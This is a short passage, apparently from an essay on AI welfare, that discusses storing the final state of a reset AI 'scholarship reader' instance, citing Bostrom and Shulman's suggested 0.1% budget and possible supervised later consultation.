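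Preserving weights would do little for the scholarship reader, because a reset destroys its notes. Bostrom and Shulman recommend storing the full final state of each instance where possible, so that someone could revive it later, and suggest spending perhaps 0.1% of the cost of running an AI on this. In the research budget, that would be about 0.14 copy-days per reset. The stored state would also let the fund consult its former reader, under supervision, about a letter that looked forged.
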